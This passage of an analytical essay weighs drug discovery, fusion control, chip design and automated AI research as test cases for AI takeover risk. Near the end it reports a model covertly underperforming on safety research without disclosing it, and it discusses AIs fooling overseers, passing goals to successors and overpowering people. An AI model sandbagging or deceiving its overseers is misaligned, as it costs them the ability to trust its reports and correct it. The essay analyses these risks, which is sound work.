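The next step was a Phase 2a trial, a small first test in people who have the disease. It randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. Insilico Medicine's *INS018_055 Phase IIa Protocol* (2024) gives safety as the main aim and the effect on the lungs as the second. To assess that effect, the researchers measured forced vital capacity, the most air someone can blow out after a full breath.

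| Group | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events | Average change in lung capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 | −20.3 mL |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 | Less favourable than at 60 mg |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 | Less favourable than at 60 mg |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 | +98.4 mL |

A gain is unusual in this disease, so the last row is encouraging. But *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the company's researchers, gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo group. Those figures imply a difference of about 119 mL between the groups, with an interval of roughly −10 to 245 mL. The data are therefore just compatible with no true difference, and the 60 mg group was also the best of the three treated groups.

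One or two odd readings can matter a lot in groups this small. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reported a 62.3 mL decline in the placebo group when the company announced its first results in 2024. That is about three times the figure the company later published. The 42 mL difference between the two averages comes to about 700 mL across the group's 17 people. Two patients in the trial, one of them on placebo, had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment.

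The drug's side effects also deserve more attention. Insilico Medicine (2025) called serious adverse events rare, but AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that seven of the 18 patients on the best-performing dose had one. Three of the 17 on placebo did too, so the difference could be due to chance. Patients most often stopped treatment because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea.

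Only a larger trial can settle these doubts. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial took rentosertib on September 9, 2026. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the trial should enrol 320 patients, each of whom will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that the trial will use 47 sites in China and mainly measure how much lung capacity patients lose in a year. Xu expects approval three to four years after the trial starts if things go well.

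### What AI shortened

| Stage | Time | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and finding a candidate drug | 18 months | Yes; the company says 2.5 to 4 years is typical |
| Getting from the candidate to tests in people | About 12 months | Perhaps a little |
| Phase 2a, from first patient to last | 14 months | No sign of it |
| From the end of Phase 2a to the first Phase 3 patient | 25 months | No sign of it |
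| Phase 3 and approval | 3 to 4 years expected | Not so far |

These stages take nearly nine to nearly ten years in total, not counting the gap between the first volunteers and the first patients. AI probably saved one to two and a half years. If a better AI had found the candidate in an afternoon, patients would get the drug about 18 months sooner still, but most of the wait would remain.

The saving on the first stage is real and seems repeatable. Insilico says it nominated 22 candidates between 2021 and 2024, taking 12 to 18 months each on average, and that each project had to make and test only about 60 to 200 molecules. But a company can nominate candidates quickly and still find that none of them help patients.

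### Other drugs designed with AI

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion, is closer to approval than rentosertib. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports two large trials in which 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on the drug had at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo and about 16% on an older pill. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes a later trial in which zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate for a rival drug that works on the same protein. Takeda expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the first quarter of 2027.

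This evidence is much stronger than any for rentosertib, but it supports a narrower claim. The rival shows that people already knew the target was worth hitting, so the computers only had to find a better molecule. People also disagree about whether to credit AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that the original developer combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The tracker also says that, as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI.

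Other candidates have failed. An AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026). In January, Chugai dropped an antibody that an AI tool had helped to refine and that was still being tested in healthy volunteers. The company told Fierce Biotech that the tool wasn't to blame, but it didn't disclose what was (*Chugai drops only AI-assisted antibody from pipeline*, 2026).

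The overall figures conflict. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from Phase 2, against 29% industry-wide. If that lasted and nothing else changed, the same number of Phase 2 trials would yield about 55% more medicines. But the data are limited, and the researchers behind rentosertib themselves wrote in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had generally failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports on a review in a leading journal that found the same bottleneck and called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

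David Shaywitz, a co-author of that review, explains why in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). He argues that AI does well when there are plenty of relevant data, a clear objective, and feedback that is fast, cheap and reliable. Predicting how proteins fold met those conditions, and so does much of molecular design. Finding out whether a drug helps people doesn't, because it takes years and no amount of computing makes a disease progress faster. Databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only a few thousand have become medicines. Shaywitz also quotes Daphne Koller, who runs an AI drug company and thinks the industry is getting good at making molecules, but often for the wrong biological targets.

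An AI that could predict which drugs will fail would help more than one that designs drugs faster. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a start-up, BioinvestGPT, that simulates trials on virtual patients. The company shared its predictions for several well-known trials with Reuters in advance, and five of the first six were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is only a promising start. If such simulations prove reliable, companies could abandon bad drugs years earlier, though they would still have to test the good ones on people.

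### Holding a plasma in place

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and releases energy. On Earth the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma away from its walls.

Engineers often stretch the plasma vertically because it performs better that way, but a stretched plasma is unstable. If it drifts upwards, the forces on it push it further up, and the drift grows exponentially. If the drift grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) every two milliseconds, a displacement of one millimetre would reach ten centimetres in about nine milliseconds. A controller has to detect the drift and change the voltages on the magnets well before then.

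This is a bounded task. The inputs are sensor readings, the outputs are voltages, each run ends after a fixed time, and anyone can check from the measurements whether the plasma stayed where it should.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes how a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic fields that confine a tokamak's plasma. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gets a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The network was trained in a simulator, which scored it on how closely the plasma matched a target current, position and shape. The team ended a run whenever the plasma entered conditions that the simulator modelled badly, so that the network wouldn't learn to rely on them.

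Then they froze the network and connected it to TCV, a real tokamak in Lausanne. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages for 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several different shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas going at once for a fifth of a second. Engineers usually design and tune several controllers separately, so one network that learns the whole job could save them a lot of work whenever they want a new shape.

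Later work has dealt with harder problems and larger machines. In 2024, a group led from Princeton tackled tearing in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. In tearing, magnetic field lines break and rejoin, and the plasma can escape. The group's AI, trained on past experiments, predicted the risk of tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the risk low.

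Other researchers are preparing for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that it would work with the company on simulating and controlling SPARC, which was then due to start up in 2027. Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and elsewhere have also trained a program to work out which parts of SPARC's inner wall shelter others from the heat. It cuts the calculation time from about half an hour to a few milliseconds.

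### The rest of the power station

Even with perfect control of the plasma, engineers would still have to invent most of a fusion power station. The walls may take the longest. Each reaction between deuterium and tritium releases a very fast neutron that magnets can't confine. Over the years, these neutrons knock atoms in the walls out of place, which may make the metal brittle or cause it to swell. No existing machine produces enough neutrons of the right energy to test materials fully. Spain is building one, but samples will have to stay in its beam for years to suffer as much damage as the walls of a working plant.

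Fuel is another problem. Seawater contains plenty of deuterium, but tritium decays by half every 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A reactor producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. The reactor would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons are lost, so the design also needs a material that multiplies them. Nobody has yet run such a system at full scale.

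Fusion also requires building the plant. ITER, the international tokamak in France, was due to make its first plasma in 2025. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 and using deuterium and tritium from 2039. Parts of the vacuum vessel hadn't fitted together properly and some cooling pipes had cracked, problems that better control software would not have prevented.

AI can help with all of this, for instance by suggesting alloys or catching a design error before anyone starts building. But the neutron damage takes years to accumulate, as lung scarring does.

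### How the two fields compare

| Feature | Drug discovery | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Known feasibility | High in general, uncertain for any one disease | High for the reaction, unproven for a cheap power station |
| Leverage | Low | Low to moderate |
| Speed | Years from first working version to wide use | Probably decades |
| Ease of checking | Good, but a trial takes years | Very good for plasma control, slow for materials |
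| Need for physical experiment | Very high | Very high |
| Need to model people | Low for the molecule, higher for running trials | Low for the plasma, higher for money and permits |

Fusion is known to be physically possible because it powers the Sun, but we don't yet know whether it will be cheaper than solar panels. In December 2022, an American laser facility produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. However, the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and a single shot is far from steady power.

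Fusion gets a slightly higher score for leverage because a country with abundant cheap power would gain an advantage over its rivals. But it would have to build the plants one at a time, and everyone could see them. A design with a hidden, more dangerous use would be an exception, like the imagined generator that turns out to be easy to convert into a bomb.

### Who was in charge

None of the AI systems in these examples seems to have had a goal beyond its narrow objective. PandaOmics produced a ranked list of genes, and Chemistry42 produced molecules that scored well against criteria its users had set. Insilico's staff, rather than either program, kept the project going when the first molecules failed. They also chose the disease, the filters and the molecules to make, and hospital doctors ran the trials.

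The plasma controller is a more interesting case because reinforcement learning does train a system to achieve a result. In that sense, the finished network was goal-directed, and it was very good at controlling a plasma. But it was a small network that turned measurements into voltages and did not compare possible futures as it ran. It also had no information about the people who could switch it off, and its training did not reward resisting them. The physicists chose the plasma shapes it should produce and the limits it had to stay within.

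Narrow programs can therefore do valuable parts of this kind of work while people handle the planning. But Insilico started on rentosertib before general-purpose models were any good, and a company starting now might hand much more of the programme to them.

### Typical work, or too weak to count?

People who expect AI to change the world through many separate gains can point to drug discovery and fusion as typical. A new drug is very valuable to the people who need it, but it arrives slowly, under the supervision of doctors and regulators, and gives its inventor no control over anyone else. A hundred such drugs and a few hundred fusion plants could change ordinary life enormously without giving anyone the means to take over. If most transformative work is like this, nanotechnology is an odd example to generalize from.

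Yudkowsky's side can answer, as was argued on Arbital about curing cancer, that advances in drug discovery or fusion would not end the AI race. Cheap fusion might even make things worse by powering more data centres. But this is a reason to reject the two fields as test cases only if one already thinks a pivotal act is necessary.

A more troubling reply is that human institutions cause the delays, so a superintelligence might not be bound by them. The rentosertib timeline partly supports this. Approval is expected between six and a quarter and seven and a quarter years after the first Phase 2a patient. Each patient takes the drug for either 12 or 52 weeks, and these two treatment periods together make up less than a fifth of that time. Most of the rest is spent finding patients, arranging and paying for the next trial, analysing results and waiting for officials. The Phase 2a trial took nine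 months to enrol its 71 patients.

People can cut these delays themselves when they care enough. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. The institutions moved several times faster than usual, largely because governments paid for factories and trials before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work. But the vaccine still took eleven months to go from design to the public, even though the virus was spreading so fast that the trials could produce results quickly. Lung scarring develops more slowly, and a superintelligence that could use every hospital in China would still need about a year to learn what a year of treatment does, unless it found an early sign that reliably predicted the result.

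An AI seeking power might not care about most of these questions. Drug trials take so long largely because a medicine has to help sick people without harming too many of them. A power station has to run safely for decades at a price customers will pay. A weapon doesn't have to meet those standards. Its makers may still need many experiments to get it to work, but we can infer little about how long a hostile AI would need from the ten years a careful company spends on a lung drug.

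## Chip design and AI research as test cases

Cheap fusion might help AI developers by supplying electricity to their data centres, but a better chip or training method would help them directly. Whoever leads in chip design and AI research can use the results to get further ahead, and so might gain a great deal of power without inventing anything as exotic as a nanofactory.

### From specification to silicon

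Making a new chip goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a specification, which states what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power.
2. They describe its behaviour in a language such as Verilog, which sets out how data move at each tick of the chip's clock.
3. They simulate that description to look for mistakes, and sometimes prove that parts of it are right.
4. Software translates it into logic gates, the simplest circuits on a chip.
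5. Engineers and software decide where everything goes and how the wires run.
6. Other programs check that signals arrive in time, that the chip won't overheat and that the factory can print the pattern.
7. The factory makes the chip, and engineers test it.

The first six steps happen on a computer. The simulations work well because the factory has already measured the building blocks. It gives designers a library of small standard circuits, with the speed, size and power consumption of each. Nobody has a library like that for mechanosynthesis. Chip design shows what molecular design might be like after years of experiments had produced such a library.

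Even with the library, designers often make mistakes. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of projects got a chip right the first time they had it made.

### AlphaChip and its critics

In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a program, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large memory blocks. It places them one at a time, as if playing a board game, and tries to minimize

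cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ set how much each matters. To estimate the length of a wire, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points the wire connects, then adds the rectangle's width and height. If the points are at (0,0), (3,1) and (2,4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The paper reported layouts at least as good as those of Google's engineers in under six hours, for work that had taken people months.

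Critics doubted that the program beat other software. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and compared it with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Both usually produced better results than the rebuilt method. Google replied that the group had not first trained the program on earlier chips, had given it far less computing power, and had stopped the training too soon. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum.

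Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips. In Trillium, one of those chips, the program placed 25 blocks with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by Google's engineers. That shows the program is useful, but a comparison with engineers doesn't show whether it beats older software given the same time and computers. Specialists argued about this for years, even though layouts can be scored numerically, because they had no agreed set of modern chips for testing the programs.

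Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, caused less argument. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the changes, and the best ones go into the next round. It found some unnecessary bits in a circuit that Google's chips use to multiply matrices. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still gave the right answers without them and put the change into an upcoming chip. By 2025 AI was also already speeding up AI development, though only slightly. AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

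### A processor in twelve hours

AI agents have since taken on nearly the whole sequence. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had turned a 219-word description into the finished layout of a small processor in 12 hours without human help. In simulation the processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz, and Verkor compared its performance to that of a cheap laptop chip from around 2011.

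This result is impressive, but the example is an easy one. The processor uses a simple, open set of instructions, and an AI can learn from many published designs. Verkor also laid it out for an academic model of a manufacturing process that no factory runs, so anyone who wanted to have it made would need to redo part of the work. A leading AI chip has many billions of transistors and has to work with new kinds of memory and packaging. Still, an agent that takes a design from a page of text to a layout is doing the integration as well as the bounded tasks. It can do this because nearly all the checks are automatic.

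### Factories set the pace

Suppose a company takes two years to design an AI chip, then four months to get the first chips back from the factory and another year to test them and build up production. If an AI did the design in a week, the chip would arrive almost two years sooner, but the factory would still process the same number of silicon wafers a month.

Raising that number is slow. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and spends about three months in the factory. The most advanced chips also need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sells about fifty a year.

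A better design can get more computing out of each wafer. If a chip did the same work in 10% less area, a factory could cut about 11% more chips from the same silicon. Developers would highly value that, and would also value getting each improvement two years earlier. But a rival without the design could still compete by buying more wafers. Factories are harder to replace because they take years to build. An AI that designs chips brilliantly therefore gives its owner only moderate leverage unless the owner also controls production.

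Better software can spread much faster, because a company can install it on every chip it already owns.

### Alignment research as the decisive task

Ngo opened his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky by saying he was more hopeful partly because AIs would at some point do most of the alignment work. He later suggested alignment research as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than engineering nanosystems because alignment research involves AI code and human psychology.

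Ngo asked whether the trouble was that people would find such work hard to oversee. Yudkowsky said instead that a task is dangerous if it requires a powerful mind to think about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find. An AI designing molecular gears would have to go out of its way to think about deceiving anyone. An AI that studies how overseers can be fooled, in order to protect them, already knows how to fool them. An AI that writes its successor's training code could pass on its own goals.

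Developers are already using AI to help build AI, though this question remains unsettled. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and that by May 2026 it succeeded on 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has defined that level as about as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

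Yudkowsky warned about a superintelligence, so humanity's survival alongside Claude doesn't refute him. But he hoped to keep an AI away from AI code and human psychology, and today's models learn from vast amounts of both. An AI that knows only nanosystems would be very different from what companies are building now.

### How much faster is the research going?

The best public measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company. They had access to test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and they held about fifteen interviews with staff.

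Much of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. If models start gaining points faster, research is probably going faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause.

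People are still in charge of the work, and mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That can be roughly consistent with research going only twice as fast. If AI did 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 55% alone, the total time would fall to

0.45/12 + 0.55 ≈ 0.59

of what it was, so research would go 1.7 times as fast. Making AI infinitely fast at the same 45% would raise this only to 1.8. For research to speed up much more, AI has to take over more of the other 55%, which presumably includes the harder decisions and the waiting for experiments to run.

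The polls may also be wrong. METR calls them very weak evidence, and it has good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging the effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its size and how it framed its questions.

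Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how strong that claim is if taken literally. It would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without any AI help if its technical employees could instead do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

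### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that showing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That's a fair worry, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR relies on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thinks the report "is missing too much."

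Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose research is speeding up. But METR took no payment, and its staff don't seem to have looked for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

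The benchmarks give more grounds for doubt. They consist of tasks that are easy to check, which AI tends to be best at. Epoch's study of its own staff's work found that such scores can hide large differences in real usefulness. METR says progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

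Given these doubts, the true speed-up could well be smaller than two, but it is unlikely to be zero. METR thinks its method could also understate the speed-up as AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at about this level. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a model crosses it by speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and that Anthropic plans to have much tighter security and monitoring by then. In August the company said its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is less useful as a warning if Anthropic can't tell when a model has crossed it.

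### Superhuman researchers in 2027?

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it to shorten its timelines sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%.

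They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
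| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last method assumes METR's estimate is right, and the trend in research taste also depends on how fast models have improved recently. The staff reports are the weak evidence that METR warned about. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would undermine the main conclusions. They also weren't sure why their earlier model had been so far off.

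The forecasts have moved a lot this year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, moved his forecast for AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt somewhat more confident in them. People should change their minds when they get new evidence, but a forecast that one report can move this far could also move back.

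Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. His estimate seems about right given such thin evidence, and it is high enough to take the possibility very seriously.

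The forecast depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Suppose the next big improvement takes a year, and each improvement makes AI do research twice as fast. If each improvement is also 1.5 times as hard to find as the one before, the next two take nine months and just under seven. If that pattern never ended, infinitely many improvements would fit into four years, so some other limit would have to stop it. But if each improvement is 2.5 times as hard to find, they take 12 months, then 15, then nearly 19, so progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better.

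Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times and isn't confident. Chips could be a bottleneck because researchers need them to test ideas, and an AI with a thousand good ideas might have enough computing power to try only ten. If so, chip factories would limit AI research as well as chip supply, and research taste would become very valuable.

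Choosing what to try is also the hardest part of a nanofactory project to turn into a bounded task. Lifland and colleagues' full model typically assumes that the best AIs had the research taste of an average researcher by September 2026, but Epoch found in November that leading models still relied on their first attempts. AI companies employ people to come up with better second attempts, so this assumption is more doubtful than the benchmark trend.

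### Whether to trust AI with it

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on safety research than on similar tasks and had not disclosed this, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

This matters a great deal for Ngo's proposal. If an AI that researches alignment reports that an idea doesn't work, people have to know whether the idea is bad or the AI didn't really try it. Otherwise, researchers could abandon a good safety method, even if the AI held back out of excessive caution and not to sabotage the work. An AI that refuses openly is less of a problem, because its overseers can give the job to someone else.

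A machine-checked proof is just as good if its author was reluctant to write it. But safety research mostly produces experiments and judgements, and checking those for errors may miss work that was never done. People can repeat a sample of the experiments or give the same task to different models, but both take time, and similar models may share the same reluctance. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes Soares, who sees the finding as a sign that developers don't understand their models well enough to let them improve each other. Soares has thought so for years, but the finding is better evidence for his view than a thought experiment.

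Capabilities research is easier to hand over to AI than alignment research because its results are easier to check. For example, a test can show whether training code runs faster. AI may therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, even if every model performs as well as it can. Ngo hoped AI would do most of the alignment work before it became dangerous, and this gap would make that less likely.

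### The two fields on the six features

| Feature | Chip design | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Known feasibility | Very high; companies do it every year | Very high for better AI, unknown for aligning a superintelligence |
| Leverage | Moderate, and higher for whoever controls the factories | Possibly very high, if the speed-up feeds on itself |
| Speed | Years, mostly because of manufacturing | Days to months, since software is easy to copy |
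| Ease of checking | Good before manufacture, but most first chips have faults | Good for capabilities, poor for alignment |
| Need for physical experiment | Low for the design, high for production | No laboratory, but a lot of computing power |
| Need to model people | Low | Low for faster code, high for alignment |

Chip design comes closest to the hope that AI can do a demanding job without thinking about people. It differs from nanotechnology mainly in that designers already know more about their materials. AI research has most of the leverage that made nanotechnology an attractive example, and using it as an example doesn't require assuming that the physics works.

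### Has AI research replaced nanotechnology?

AI research is now a much better test case than nanotechnology for asking when AI might become able to overpower people. Companies are already automating it, METR can try to measure how fast, and researchers can check this year's forecasts against next year's results. Nobody can test claims about nanofactories this way. The companies themselves chose to automate AI research and are spending enormous sums on it, though a critic can still object that it is another example people picked for its power.

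AI research is also a fairer test of what kind of mind the work requires. So far, models have sped up the research as assistants, while people set the goals. That supports Drexler's view that people can keep the planning for themselves. But forecasts of a superhuman researcher assume that AI will take over choosing experiments too, because much of the remaining speed-up would have to come from that. If those forecasts come true, somebody will have built the capable, general planner Yudkowsky was worried about, and he won't need an argument about molecular nanotechnology to show that somebody would.

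AI research can't replace nanotechnology as a test case for what happens next, because an AI that is superb at AI research is still software on other people's computers. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, that AIs emerging from such a feedback loop could "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily win a war against humanity. That prediction again depends on how much a very clever designer can do without years of experiments, and a faster rise in benchmark scores at Anthropic is no evidence about that.
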